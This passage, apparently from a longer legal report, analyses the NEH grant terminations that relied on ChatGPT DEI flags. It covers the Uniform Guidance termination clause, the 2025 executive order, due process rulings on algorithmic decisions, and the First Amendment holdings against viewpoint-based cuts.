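The Uniform Guidance binds recipients only through each agency's own regulations, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *OMB Proposes Significant Revisions to the Uniform Guidance for Grants and Agreements* (2026). NEH and other agencies have adopted the termination clause.

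An agency must follow its own regulations until it changes them. Lawyers call this the Accardi rule, after *United States ex rel. Accardi v. Shaughnessy* (1954). Immigration regulations required an appeals board to use its own judgment in deciding whether to suspend a deportation. Joseph Accardi alleged that, before the board ruled on his case, the Attorney General had circulated a list of "unsavory characters" he wanted deported that included Accardi's name. The Supreme Court held that Accardi should have the chance to prove this, because a board that merely followed the list would have broken the regulations.

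A termination list from DOGE is clearly similar, but a grantee would need to identify a regulation that reserved the decision to somebody else. The rule is easier to use when an agency skips its own procedures. In *Vitarelli v. Seaton* (1959), the Interior Department could have dismissed an employee without giving any reason. It instead dismissed him as a security risk, and the Supreme Court reinstated him because the department had not followed its procedures for security cases. By the same logic, an agency that accuses a grantee of breach has to follow the procedures for breach, even if it could have ended the award on another ground.

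The rule has limits. In *American Farm Lines v. Black Ball Freight Service* (1970), the Supreme Court let an agency relax rules it had adopted for its own convenience, unless the person complaining could show substantial harm. The historian of the plastics industry could probably meet that test, since a short reply would have shown that ChatGPT had misclassified the project. A grantee whose project the agency had plainly classified correctly would have more difficulty. Even if a court finds a violation, it may only require the agency to start again and follow its rules.

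### Whose priorities count?

OMB's *Guidance for Grants and Agreements* (2020) allowed agencies, from 13 August 2020, to end an award that "no longer effectuates the program goals or agency priorities". Since a 2024 revision, they may do so only under the award's own terms.

Suppose an agency invited projects in 2023 that would bring new audiences to museums, and its leaders in 2025 think such projects waste money. Under the government's reading of the clause, the agency can end an award from that competition because it no longer serves the agency's priorities. The states that sued read the clause as referring to the goals and priorities the award was made to serve, so the agency could not use it to end the grant as long as the project can still bring in new audiences.

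Twenty states, the District of Columbia and the governors of three other states brought the case against OMB and a group of agencies including NEH. The plaintiffs held at least 1,180 active grants worth more than $5.3 billion. Many of the letters ending their earlier grants had contained little more than a statement that the work no longer matched the agency's priorities.

Talwani noted that "the" program goals suggests a particular set, and that an award can "no longer" serve a goal only if it once did. She thought the clause more naturally referred to the original goals and priorities, but this was not the only reading, since "agency priorities" could include new ones. The government pointed out that a neighbouring provision refers to the "purposes for which the Federal award was made", so OMB could have used similar words in the priorities clause if it had meant original priorities. Talwani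 accepted that this gave the government some support.

A bigger problem, she found, was that the government's reading would make the other grounds for termination pointless. An agency would never need a grantee's consent, or proof of a breach, if it could declare that funding this grantee was no longer a priority. The rest of the Uniform Guidance also requires agencies to design programmes with clear goals, list their funding priorities when they invite applications, and measure recipients against those goals. Announcing priorities would serve little purpose if they could change the day after the award.

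The government objected that judges would have to work out when each new priority arose. Talwani replied that judges would only have to read the funding notice.

For the clause's history, she relied on OMB's 2020 explanation. Commenters had feared that the clause would let agencies end awards without sufficient cause, and OMB answered that agencies could not terminate grants arbitrarily. Both of its examples involved new evidence about a project rather than a change of mind about the programme's goals. The evidence showed either that the project was not achieving those goals or that its objective might not be feasible.

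The later history helps the states less than her opinion suggests. In October 2023 OMB proposed deleting the clause. One commenter welcomed this because it would stop agencies from ending successful projects when priorities shifted, so at least some people already read the clause as the government does. OMB kept the clause in its final revision of April 2024 and did not correct that reading.

Her last argument came from the Constitution's Spending Clause, which lets Congress attach conditions to federal money. Under *Pennhurst State School and Hospital v. Halderman* (1981), those conditions must be clear enough for a state to know what it is accepting. A state cannot knowingly agree to serve priorities that do not exist yet. The government answered that the termination clause imposes no condition, and that no state could be surprised by a power published in the Code of Federal Regulations.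 This reply is fair about the power's existence, but it assumes that the termination clause already means what the government says.

### What the July ruling changed

Talwani issued a declaration of what the clause means, without an injunction ordering agencies to do or stop anything. Agencies can still use the clause for awards that fail to serve their original goals. Some coverage implied a broader ruling; Casey (2026), in *Federal judge bars Trump administration from using obscure clause*, reported for the Associated Press that the ruling prevented the administration from relying on the clause to make cuts.

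The government did not contest two other limits the states had sought. It accepted that the clause does not let an agency withhold money Congress has appropriated because the agency's priorities have changed. It also accepted that agencies cannot use the clause if the award's terms leave it out, though it disputed how far this applied to older awards. The 2020 version said agencies "should" specify the termination terms, and the 2024 revision changed "should" to "must." Talwani did not need to settle that dispute, but it could affect the many NEH grants that predate the revision.

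The ruling did not reopen any grant that an agency had already ended, because the states had not asked for that. It also left two alternative claims undecided. An order on one of three claims is usually not final, and a party can normally appeal only after a final judgment. It is unclear whether the government will appeal.

The declaration binds only the parties, but the clause must mean the same thing for state and private universities. Other grantees can therefore cite Judge Talwani's reasoning, although judges elsewhere are free to reject it.

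Fox asked ChatGPT whether projects related to DEI, a test taken from the new administration's priorities. Under Talwani's reading, the relevant question is whether a project still serves the goals in its original funding notice. If the agency requested work on minority communities in that notice, a correct "yes" from ChatGPT is evidence that the grantee is doing what the agency paid for, and a reviewer who confirmed the flag would have confirmed a reason to keep the grant.

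### The NEH letter against the rules

McMahon did not decide whether the NEH letters complied with the Uniform Guidance, so the analysis below applies the rules but is not a court holding. She did note that the grantees had received "materially identical" notices.

The most common version of the letter cited section 200.340 and claimed "several reasonable causes" for termination. That phrase does not appear in the section, which lists four specific grounds. The letter combined at least two of those grounds, NEH's priorities and the conditions of the grant agreement, and added the President's agenda and the government's fiscal interests. It contained no finding about the project or the grantee's conduct.

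The mention of grant conditions matters most. NEH had no reason to mention them unless it meant that the grantee had broken them, and in that case it should have considered whether special conditions would solve the problem and given the grantee a chance to object. *Vitarelli* gives grantees a good argument that NEH could not allege a breach without following the procedure for one. NEH could reply that its real ground was priorities, which requires no hearing under section 200.342, but then it would have to defend the reading of the clause that Talwani rejected.

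The letter also said that "exceptional circumstances" made the traditional notification process impossible, but did not say what they were. The termination sections make no exception for urgency, and the evidence in the lawsuit suggests that the deadline came from DOGE. Still, it is hard to say which rule this sentence broke, because the letter was a written notice with an effective date and section 200.341 does not require advance warning. The clearer fault is that a grantee could not tell from the letter why NEH had chosen its grant.

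### Must the notice mention software?

Sections 200.340 to 200.342 do not require an agency to tell a grantee that software flagged the award. Rules written for government AI could add that duty, and so could the Constitution where it requires notice.

The grant rules have no equivalent to the notice required by the Fair Credit Reporting Act. Under that Act, a lender that refuses credit because of a credit report must tell the applicant and name the company that supplied the report. The applicant can then get the report and look for mistakes.

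A grantee could argue that the "reasons" in section 200.341 include the flag, which is plausible if the agency had no other basis for its decision. The agency could answer that its reason was the project's subject and that it used ChatGPT only to identify that subject. A notice saying "your project on plastics promotes DEI" would probably satisfy the section without naming any tool, and it would have given the historian most of the information needed to object. NEH's letters gave grantees neither the classification nor its source.

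Disclosing the tool would still have helped grantees. A grantee who knew that a model had read only a one-paragraph description would have known to send the full application and which records to request in a lawsuit.

### The August 2025 order

On 7 August 2025, four months after the NEH terminations, President Trump issued Executive Order 14332, *Improving Oversight of Federal Grantmaking*. The order requires each agency head to name a senior appointee to set up a review of new funding announcements and discretionary awards. Awards must, where applicable, advance the President's policy priorities. Appointees must use their independent judgment and may not routinely defer to other people's recommendations. Peer review can continue, but only as advice.

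The order also directs agencies to include terms allowing termination for convenience in future discretionary grants and, as far as the law allows, to add them to existing ones. The idea comes from procurement contracts, where the government may end an agreement because doing so suits it, without showing that the contractor is at fault. The contractor can usually recover its costs and some profit on the work already done.

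A clear convenience clause in a new award would be much harder to challenge than the priorities clause. Talwani was interpreting only one regulation, and a grantee who signs an agreement containing a convenience clause can hardly claim not to have known about it. Adding the clause to an existing award is more doubtful, because the grantee accepted the money on different terms.

OMB's proposed rewrite of the Uniform Guidance would codify the order in regulation. It would widen the grounds for termination and let agencies suspend an award for up to 90 days in their own interest, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *Proposed 2 CFR Part 200 Changes* (2026). Nonprofit Brief's *The Grant Rule Freeze Is Now Law* (2026) adds that the proposal would narrow the already limited appeal rights for discretionary terminations.

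OMB argues that agencies need more oversight because federal awards promoted a "woke" agenda between 2021 and 2024. It cites, among other evidence, a Senate committee report on science grants that came from the keyword search by Senator Ted Cruz's aides. OMB is therefore relying partly on a list of software flags to justify the rule that would make it easier to act on such lists.

Opposition has been heavy. Roll Call's *Critics mount offensive against change to federal grant rules* (2026) counted almost half a million responses. The stopgap act that blocks the rule passed the Senate 90 to 6 and the House 370 to 48, although those votes were also about keeping the government open. The text in the Congressional Record (2026) would have suspended the rule even if OMB had issued it before the act became law. But the block expires on 11 December, and *Urge Congress to Block the OMB Rule and Support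 Science*, an undated campaign page, warned that none of the funding bills then proposed would continue it.

### An appointee's review is not an error check

The 2025 order requires a senior appointee to exercise independent judgment, but that does not supply the human review missing at NEH. The order is aimed at officials who approve whatever expert panels recommend, and it does not mention deference to software. The appointee decides whether the government should want a project, which is a separate question from whether the software that flagged the project described it correctly.

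An appointee can apply the administration's priorities correctly and still end the wrong grant. Suppose she reads that a project is "#DEI" and that the administration does not fund DEI. It follows that the grant should end, but the project is actually a history of plastics and building codes. Her policy judgment would not reveal the mistake. A programme officer could find it by opening the application, but has no authority to set the administration's priorities.

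An agency that wants both kinds of review should therefore have the programme officer check the facts first and give the appointee a corrected description. The order also calls for yearly reviews of existing awards, and an appointee with thousands to review will be tempted to let software choose which ones to read. If that happens, the programme officer's check becomes more necessary, because the appointee will mainly see projects the software has already flagged.

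## When does the Constitution require a hearing?

The Constitution requires a hearing before an agency ends a grant only if the grantee has a property interest in the money, and recent federal decisions have mostly held that grantees do not. If a court found such an interest, the Supreme Court's cases suggest the agency would have to give written reasons and a chance to reply, but would not have to hold anything like a trial.

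The NEH judgment does not decide whether the Constitution requires a hearing, because McMahon did not rest it on procedural due process. Her Fifth Amendment ruling was about equal protection, which courts apply to the federal government through that amendment's Due Process Clause. Headlines that the cuts violated the Fifth Amendment therefore do not mean that NEH had to hold hearings.

### What counts as property

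In *Goldberg v. Kelly*, the Supreme Court held that New York City had to offer a hearing before it stopped a family's welfare payments. The city had been giving seven days' notice and a chance to object in writing, with a hearing only after the payments stopped. Recipients had a property interest in the payments because the law entitled everyone who met its conditions to receive them, and a family wrongly cut off might have nothing to live on while it waited for a hearing. The city had to let recipients speak in person and question the witnesses against them, and an impartial official had to give reasons for the decision.

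*Board of Regents v. Roth* (1972) limits when a person who is denied a benefit has a right to a hearing. The person needs a "legitimate claim of entitlement" to the benefit, not just a need for it or a hope of getting it. That claim has to come from a source outside the Constitution, such as a statute, regulation or agreement. David Roth had a one-year contract to teach at a Wisconsin state university, which declined to rehire him and gave no reason. The Court held that he had no right to a hearing because nothing in his contract, state law or university policy entitled him to a second year.

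Someone who applies for a discretionary grant is in Roth's position, since no rule requires the agency to choose that project. Someone who already holds an award has a better argument. In the same opinion, the Court noted that due process protects teachers whom a public college dismisses during the term of their contracts. A scholar whose fellowship NEH ended in its fourth month is in a somewhat similar position, because the award was also cut off before its term ended.

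### The Vera Institute decision

Most judges have instead compared grantees to government contractors. The fullest recent example involves the Justice Department's Office of Justice Programs, which in April 2025 ended 376 awards worth more than $820 million. It told the recipients in identical emails that the awards no longer served its goals or priorities. Five nonprofits sued, led by the Vera Institute of Justice, a criminal justice reform group. Their lawyers attached Judge Amit Mehta's July 2025 opinion to Democracy Forward's *Plaintiffs-Appellants' Emergency Motion for an Injunction Pending Appeal* (2025).

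Mehta held that the main APA claims belonged in another court, but he considered the due process claim himself and dismissed it because the grantees had not shown even a plausible property interest. Two weeks later, in *Vera Institute of Justice v. U.S. Department of Justice* (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2025), he confirmed that he had dismissed the case both for lack of jurisdiction and for failure to state a claim. The summary in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's entry of the same name mentions a lack of jurisdiction and of a valid APA claim, but omits the due process ruling.

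The grantees argued that the Uniform Guidance gave them an entitlement by limiting the grounds for termination. Mehta rejected this for three reasons:

- **The regulation is permissive.** It lists circumstances in which an agency "may" end an award. Under the precedents he followed, a rule creates an entitlement only if it tells officials that a particular outcome must follow from particular facts.
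- **Any real limit is in the award.** The priorities clause has no effect unless the agency has put it in the award's terms. A grantee who says that the agency broke those terms is therefore making a claim for breach of contract.
- **The government has too many contracts.** Mehta quoted an earlier decision that thought it "unimaginable" for agencies to hold a hearing before every act that might breach one.

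He treated the awards as contracts because both sides had taken on obligations. One award contained 52 conditions, and recipients had promised to supply data on their programmes and to report fraud. He also noted that the federal appeals court in Washington had never found that a contractor has a property interest in expected payments.

The first of these reasons is the weakest. A rule that an employer "may" dismiss staff for misconduct is also permissive, but it gives them some security if it means that the employer may dismiss them only for misconduct. The question is whether the agency can end the award on a ground that is not on the list. The test that Mehta applied came from a Supreme Court case about prisoners' liberty. The Court abandoned it for such claims in *Sandin v. Conner* (1995), although judges still use similar reasoning about property.

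His point about contracts is stronger but incomplete, because a tenured professor's job is a contract too. The Second Circuit, which is hearing the NEH appeal, addressed this in *S & D Maintenance v. Goldin* (1988), after New York City stopped paying a company that serviced its parking meters. The court reasoned that due process protects contracts that give a person a status of extreme dependence, like a welfare recipient's, or of permanence, like a tenured professor's. It found no property interest because an ordinary contract to service parking meters provides neither.

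In *Lujan v. G & G Fire Sprinklers* (2001), California had withheld money from a subcontractor without a hearing, on the ground that the company had underpaid its workers. The Supreme Court assumed that the company had a property interest in the payments, but held that an ordinary lawsuit for breach of contract was all the process it was due. If that reasoning covers grants, a grantee with a property interest may still not be entitled to a hearing before termination, as long as a court can award the money later.

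Other judges have found that recipients have a property interest in federal money that Congress has appropriated and they have accepted. Mehta acknowledged two such decisions, one from California in 2017 and one from Maryland in 2025, but was unpersuaded because both relied on brief citations to *Roth* and similar cases. The Maryland judge had made the point in a footnote, and an appeals court had put that judge's order on hold.

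The grantees appealed in July 2025. The appeals court in Washington refused an emergency injunction on 1 August and heard argument on 14 October. The judges appeared sceptical, according to Bloomberg Law's *DC Cir. Questions Challenges to DOJ Grant, Program Terminations* (2025), and Judge Neomi Rao said the court had "long treated" grants as contracts. The appeal was apparently still undecided in May 2026, when Mehta extended an order stopping the department from spending the five nonprofits' money elsewhere. Even a win for the grantees might not change the law on hearings, because Democracy Forward left the constitutional claims out of its emergency motion and concentrated on the APA.

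### The best argument for a property interest

An individual fellow has a better case than the nonprofits had. Katalin Balog, a philosopher at Rutgers University–Newark, held a $60,000 NEH fellowship for 2025. She alleges that NEH required her to take leave from her teaching job. She had received part of the money when NEH ended the award on 3 April.

Balog's argument would begin with her fellowship's fixed term. *Roth* distinguishes a person who hopes for another year from one whom the government removes partway through a year it had promised. Balog was in the second position, and her fellowship, like a job, was meant to support her while she worked.

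The next step is to show that NEH could not end the fellowship whenever it liked. Under Judge Talwani's reading of the priorities clause, an agency cannot end an award merely because its priorities have changed. That ruling helps, and Mehta did not have it. The federal payment rules also contain the mandatory language that he could not find in the termination rule. With a few exceptions, they forbid an agency to withhold payment for allowable costs while an award runs. The government could reply that the duty to pay ends when the award does, or that the rules do not cover individual fellows.

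Balog's reliance on the fellowship also supports her claim to a property interest. Giving up a salary does not by itself create an entitlement, because people often arrange their lives around money that nobody has promised them. But in *Perry v. Sindermann* (1972), decided on the same day as *Roth*, the Supreme Court held that a teacher without formal tenure might have a property interest based on a mutual understanding with his college. NEH required Balog to rely on its money as a condition of the award, which is good evidence that both sides expected the fellowship to last the year. The condition also made her dependent on the payments, which brings her closer to the status that *S & D Maintenance* described.

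This argument is reasonable, but a trial court following the recent decisions would probably reject it. It would also fail if the award lets the agency terminate for convenience, a term the August 2025 executive order calls for in future awards. A grantee can hardly claim to be entitled to money that the agreement allows the agency to stop paying at any time.

*Roth* also left open claims to a hearing based on liberty rather than property. The government may owe a person a hearing if it damages their reputation while taking away a job or a legal status, and the appeals court in Washington has held that total exclusion from government contracting affects a protected liberty interest. An agency that publicly accuses a grantee of fraud and then bars it from future awards could therefore owe it a hearing even if the grant was not property, but an agency that cites only changed priorities has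 made no such accusation.

### How much process is due

If a court finds a property interest, it decides what procedure the agency must follow by applying *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). George Eldridge had been receiving federal disability benefits when officials concluded that he had recovered. They sent him a questionnaire, obtained reports from his doctor and a psychiatric consultant, told him their tentative reasons and let him respond in writing. He argued that he was entitled to a hearing in person before his payments stopped. The Supreme Court disagreed after weighing three factors:

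1. The private interest that the government's action affects.
2. The risk of a wrongful loss under the existing procedure, and the probable value of additional safeguards.
3. The government's interest, including the cost and administrative burden of those safeguards.

Disability benefits did not depend on financial need, so losing them usually caused less hardship than losing welfare. Eligibility depended largely on medical reports, which people can answer in writing. Eldridge could also have a full hearing later and collect the missed benefits if he won.

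Courts sometimes require a limited hearing before a termination and a fuller one afterwards. In *Cleveland Board of Education v. Loudermill* (1985), a school security guard lost his job over a false statement on his application. State law allowed his employer to dismiss him only for cause. The Supreme Court held that before the dismissal he should have had notice of the charge, an explanation of the evidence and a chance to tell his side, with a fuller hearing afterwards. It described the first step as a check against mistaken decisions. This two-step process is probably the closest model for terminating a fellowship.

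The Constitution does not require a hearing when an agency makes a single decision about everyone. In *Londoner v. Denver* (1908), the Supreme Court required a hearing for landowners whom the city charged individually for paving a street. In *Bi-Metallic Investment Co. v. State Board of Equalization* (1915), it required none when Colorado raised the valuation of all taxable property in Denver by 40%. Closing an entire grant programme resembles Colorado's across-the-board increase, while ending particular awards because of what each project is about is closer to Denver's individual charges.

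### A fellowship cancelled before it began

Elizabeth Kadetsky, the English professor who says NEH required her to take a year's leave, had a $60,000 award for a book about a 1962 temple theft and the international antiquities trade. NEH cancelled the award on 3 April 2025, before her grant period was to start on 1 May. This example assumes that she had a property interest and that software had flagged her project. No court has applied *Mathews* to her case.

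Her private interest is larger than the $60,000, because she may also have lost a year's salary. How much she lost depends on whether her university, which might already have hired someone to teach her classes, could take her back on four weeks' notice. She was unlikely to face the destitution that concerned the Court in *Goldberg*. But if a court restored the money two years later, that would not fully repair the harm, because she would already have lost the year she had set aside for writing.

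The software matters most to the second factor, the risk of a wrongful loss, which is the chance that a terminated award did not meet the agency's test for termination. That risk depends on the tool's error rate and on how many wrong flags the reviewers catch. Under *Mathews*, courts assess the risk across the general run of cases, so a grantee would need evidence about the tool's overall performance, and one absurd answer about plastics would not be enough.

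For a termination, the share of flags that are wrong is more useful than the tool's overall accuracy, because only people with flagged grants stand to lose anything. In the earlier example of 1,500 grants, the government could call the tool 81% accurate because it sorts 1,215 of them correctly, while a grantee could answer that two-thirds of its flags are wrong. The parties in *Mathews* had a similar dispute. Of the decisions that reached a late stage of appeal, 58.6% were reversed, but those reversals made up only 3.3% of all decisions. The Court warned that such figures rarely settle whether a procedure is fair.

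The value of a safeguard is the number of mistakes it would prevent. Suppose that reviewers overturn 20% of the wrong flags, leaving 351 terminations, 216 of them wrong. If the agency first sent those 351 grantees the reason and the evidence, and their replies exposed half of the remaining mistakes, it would avoid 108 wrongful terminations. At half an hour per reply, this would take about 176 hours, or 1.6 hours for each mistake avoided. The one-half figure is invented, but if replies exposed only a tenth of the mistakes, the safeguard would still take only about eight hours for each one avoided. Grantees know their own projects and could explain in one paragraph that, for example, a book is about building codes.

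The office that cancelled Vera's grant could have learned from such a reply that the awards it was ending served its own new priorities. It told grantees that those priorities included fighting violent crime and helping victims of trafficking, and Mehta observed that the plaintiffs' awards had the same purposes. He called the terminations "unquestionably arbitrary, at least in lay terms".

The government has an interest in saving staff time, limiting what it pays out while it waits, and staying free to change policy. Asking Kadetsky for a reply would have done little harm to any of these interests. NEH had 28 days before her grant period began, enough to give her ten days to respond and an official two weeks to decide. NEH could still have adopted new priorities, and her reply would only have helped it check whether her book conflicted with them.

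On these facts, NEH should have told her why it proposed to cancel the award, shown her the evidence (including the flag and the text the software based it on), and let her respond in writing before it decided. She would probably not be entitled to an in-person hearing, because the application and draft chapters show what the book is about and nobody's honesty is in doubt.

The official who reads the reply must also be able to reverse the decision, because otherwise the chance to respond is worthless. *Goldberg* also requires the decision-maker to be impartial. A letter to McDonald would have achieved little once DOGE had refused his own requests to spare grants. Running the reply through the same prompt would be no better if the prompt caused the error. No court appears to have held that due process always requires a human decision-maker, but in practice it would be hard to provide a meaningful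 chance to respond without one.

### Rulings on algorithms and due process

Courts have applied these principles to software used to cut disability budgets, rate teachers and accuse people of fraud. Each of these cases involved a stronger property interest than most grantees have.

In *K.W. v. Armstrong*, adults with developmental disabilities challenged a program that Idaho used to set their yearly Medicaid budgets for care. Many budgets fell sharply, but the state's notices did not explain why, and at first the state refused to reveal its formula, calling it a trade secret. In 2015 the Ninth Circuit upheld an order that blocked the cuts because the notices were inadequate. The state had also discarded about two-thirds of the records it had collected to build the formula because they were incomplete or contained errors. In 2016 the trial judge found the resulting tool so unreliable that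 using it deprived people of their benefits arbitrarily. He ordered the state to fix the tool and test it regularly, so explaining the formula clearly would not have been enough.

The school district in *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017) rated teachers partly by a score for how much their students' test results had improved compared with the state average, and it used low scores as grounds for dismissal. SAS, the company that calculated the scores, kept its code secret. The teachers' expert had far more access to the code than any teacher would, but still could not reproduce the scores. The judge found that teachers had no meaningful way to make sure their scores were right, and so risked losing their jobs by mistake.

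That ruling allowed the due process claim to go to trial and was not a final judgment against the district. The parties settled later in 2017, when the district agreed not to dismiss teachers over scores they could not verify. The judge had also concluded that if SAS's trade secrets made a fair process impossible, the district would have to drop the policy, but SAS would not have to disclose its code.

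*Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019) concerned MiDAS, Michigan's system for detecting unemployment fraud. The claimants alleged that MiDAS automatically found them guilty of fraud, often after sending a questionnaire to an online account they no longer used. Michigan then demanded repayment with heavy penalties and took money from wages and tax refunds. The Sixth Circuit held that people have a property interest in unemployment benefits, and that the law already clearly required notice and a chance to be heard before the state took them away. Assuming at that stage that the allegations were true, the court let the claim proceed against officials who had allegedly helped set up and run the system, so using software did not shield them from suit.

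The Michigan Supreme Court considered the same system in *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022) and held that people whose money the state had seized without a fair process could sue for damages under the Michigan constitution's due process clause. The state agreed to pay $20 million to settle. The decision is about remedies under state law and does not give federal grantees a right to damages.

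### From people to institutions

A grantee with a property interest could use most of the reasoning in these cases. The Idaho and Houston decisions support a right to learn and check the reason for a flag, and the Michigan litigation shows why notice has to come before the loss. If the agency disclosed a ChatGPT rationale, a grantee could challenge it more easily than a Houston score, because the grantee could compare it with the project without seeing any code.

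These cases' findings on property interests apply less well to grants. Idaho had to provide care to people who met the conditions of its programme, and Michigan had to pay benefits to unemployed workers who qualified. The Houston teachers had rights in their jobs under their contracts and Texas law. An agency chooses among grant applicants at its discretion, so the grantee's entitlement, if any, begins with the award. The Michigan cases also concern penalties that took money people already had, so they would help a grantee more if the agency demanded repayment than if it stopped future instalments.

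A university or charity usually has other income, which reduces its private interest under *Mathews*. When Vera and the other nonprofits asked for their money while they appealed, Mehta noted that none claimed it would have to close without the funds. They had lost staff and could not continue some of their work, but he found those harms meaningful rather than grave enough for emergency relief. A state government cannot bring a due process claim, because the Supreme Court held in *South Carolina v. Katzenbach* (1966) that a state is not a "person" whom the Due Process Clause protects. The same rule probably excludes many state universities, though not professors who hold fellowships in their own names.

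People who depend on an institution's grant may have no claim either. In *O'Bannon v. Town Court Nursing Center* (1980), the government stopped funding a nursing home, and its residents asked for a hearing because they would have to move. The Supreme Court held that they had no right to a hearing because the decision affected them only indirectly. Lee Jasperse, a teaching fellow at the University of Chicago, lost a fellowship he had won at the Massachusetts Historical Society when NEH ended the $30,000 in funding it depended on. Under *O'Bannon*, the government would argue that only the society could have asked for a hearing, even though Jasperse lost a year of research.

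## Does human review help if the test itself is unlawful?

Human review can save a grant when software has misapplied a lawful test, but it does little when the test itself is unlawful, because a careful reviewer only applies that test more accurately. Judge McMahon held that DOGE's grounds for ending NEH grants violated the First Amendment and equal protection. The grantees would probably have won on both claims even if a person had checked every ChatGPT answer.

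ChatGPT answered yes for both the Boston Pops recordings and a documentary about the Colfax Massacre, in which a white militia killed dozens of Black men in Louisiana in 1873. A competent reviewer would have rejected the flag on the Pops. But when lawyers asked Fox about the documentary, he agreed with ChatGPT because the film was "focused on a singular race". He described the film accurately, but ending its grant for that reason was unconstitutional.

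People had made many of the DEI ratings, but that did not help either. McMahon counted the NEH staff's own ratings among the evidence of an unconstitutional purpose.

### Whose speech does a grant pay for?

Nobody has a right to a humanities grant. But *Perry v. Sindermann*, the case about the teacher without formal tenure, also held that the government may not deny a benefit for a reason that infringes free speech. The government has more freedom when it pays people to deliver its own message. In *Rust v. Sullivan* (1991), the Supreme Court let the government bar clinics from counselling patients about abortion within a federal family-planning programme.

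McMahon therefore had to decide whether a book written on an NEH grant is the government's speech or the author's. She looked at the programme's history, who the public would think was speaking, and how far the government controlled the content. Congress created NEH to encourage "freedom of thought, imagination, and inquiry". NEH's terms require a disclaimer that the work does not necessarily represent the agency's views. Grantees may hold the copyright, while NEH keeps only a licence to use the work. These facts pointed to private speech, which the government may fund selectively but may not penalise for its viewpoint.

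### Is DEI a subject or a viewpoint?

Fox asked in the prompt whether a project related to DEI, not whether it supported DEI. A book attacking diversity programmes also relates to DEI, so the prompt, read literally, selected projects by subject. Governments often decline to fund particular subjects.

McMahon answered that DEI is itself the viewpoint that excluding historically disadvantaged groups is undesirable, and that the prompt served only to find views the government disliked. Her evidence of the government's purpose is more persuasive than her definition of DEI. In May 2025, DOGE announced on X that future NEH grants would go to "non-DEI, pro-America causes". Fox testified that *My Underground Mother*, a documentary about Jewish women's slave labour during the Holocaust, belonged on the list partly because it amplified the voices of marginalised women.

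*Rosenberger v. University of Virginia* (1995) also helps the grantees. The university paid to print student publications but refused to pay for a Christian magazine, and its defenders said the university was excluding religion as a subject. The Supreme Court called this viewpoint discrimination because the magazine discussed ordinary topics from a religious perspective. The Court reached this conclusion even though the rule might also have excluded atheist writers.

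Many of the flagged projects took no position on DEI. One would have published all the surviving inscribed laws of classical Rome, and another would have restored a Dutch colonial house in Albany. McMahon held that these mistakes were no defence, citing *Heffernan v. City of Paterson* (2016). In that case, a police officer's superiors demoted him because they wrongly thought he was campaigning for a mayoral candidate. He could still sue because the legal question was why they had acted. A reviewer who caught the mistake about Roman law would have saved that grant, but the agency would still have applied an unlawful test to the others.

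McMahon separately held that DOGE had penalised grantees for their perceived association with the Biden administration. This holding matters most for the 400 or so grants without a DEI flag, where a reviewer could have corrected little except the date of an award. It looks more open to challenge than the DEI ruling, because grants usually last only a few years, so most of those still open in March 2025 would have dated from the Biden years anyway, and expert panels had recommended them. But there was direct evidence of political motive, including talking points in which McDonald wrote that the President "does not like" the terminated grants.

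### The government's funding precedents

The government argued that it need not subsidise every kind of speech. Besides *Rust*, it relied on *Regan v. Taxation With Representation* (1983), in which the Supreme Court let Congress deny a lobbying group the use of tax-deductible donations. McMahon distinguished both cases because Congress had set the limits in them. The NEH statute encourages work on minority communities and sets no limit on DEI, and Congress had given DOGE no power over the grants.

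*National Endowment for the Arts v. Finley* (1998) is closer, because it concerned another part of the same statute. Congress had told the arts agency to consider "general standards of decency" when judging applications. The Supreme Court upheld this instruction, noting that an agency with limited money has to make subjective judgments about quality. But it warned that the government could not use such judgments to penalise disfavoured viewpoints. McMahon relied on that warning, and in any case DOGE had not judged the quality of the projects.

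McMahon's answer to *Rust* and *Regan* depends heavily on who made the rule. The government would have a much stronger case if Congress barred NEH from funding a subject, or if the Chairperson announced new priorities for future awards. She accepted that a new administration may prefer different scholarship in future, within the limits of the statute and the Constitution. Under *Regan*, though, even Congress may not aim a subsidy at suppressing "dangerous ideas". A law that barred funding for all research on immigration would be easier to defend than one that barred it only for research that favours immigration.

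### Judges and scholars who see it differently

The government's best authority is *National Association of Diversity Officers in Higher Education v. Trump*, decided in February 2026 by the Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Maryland and Virginia. The court overturned a trial judge's ruling that had blocked President Trump's January 2025 order against DEI grants. It reasoned that a President may set priorities and tell his subordinates to make funding decisions based on them, and that it was not for judges to decide whether equity should be one of those priorities.

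The ruling is narrower than that reasoning suggests. The plaintiffs challenged the order itself, not particular terminations, and argued only that this part was too vague. Their free-speech argument concerned another provision, which required grantees to certify that they ran no illegal DEI programmes. The Fourth Circuit left grantees free to sue over individual terminations. Chief Judge Albert Diaz, who wrote the opinion, added separately that the evidence suggested "important programs terminated by keyword".

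The decision does expose a weak point in McMahon's reasoning. She compared the NEH terminations to *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society* (2013), in which the Supreme Court struck down a rule requiring groups that received federal AIDS money to adopt a policy against prostitution. That rule governed what the groups said outside the funded programme, whereas DOGE looked only at the funded projects. The Fourth Circuit treated that difference as important, so the comparison is doubtful, although *Rosenberger* supports McMahon's result without it.

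Judges on the Seventh Circuit, the appeals court in Chicago, also seemed unconvinced when an Illinois nonprofit asked them to block cuts to its education grants. Law360's *7th Circ. Wary Of Reviving Bid To Block DEI Grant Cuts* reports that they questioned whether the cuts were viewpoint discrimination, though questions at a hearing are weak evidence of how judges will rule.

The Justice Department takes a broader position, arguing in the University of California researchers' case that the First Amendment does not apply to competitively awarded grants (Law360, *DOJ Seeks To Beat UC Researchers' Challenge Of Grant Axings*). Its lawyer in Harvard's funding case told a sceptical appeals court in October that "there's no First Amendment right to money" (The Harvard Crimson, *Trump Administration Asks First Circuit to Reinstate Harvard Funding Cuts*, 2026). That is true, but the rule in *Perry*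 limits the government's reasons for withholding money even from people who have no right to it.

Scholars describe the law as unsettled. In *First Amendment Likely Precludes Trump Administration's Canceling DEI-Promoting Contracts, Ninth Circuit Rules*, the First Amendment specialist Eugene Volokh (2026) calls it "complicated". He starts with an example from *Rust* that favours the government: Congress could set up an endowment to promote democracy abroad without also funding rival political philosophies. By analogy, an administration that opposes DEI need not pay for work promoting it. The analogy works for a programme that has its own message, but McMahon found that NEH does not have one. Georgetown Law (2025) also finds the doctrine blurred. It says the government has more leeway when it awards grants on merit, but may not impose viewpoint-based limits on private expression.

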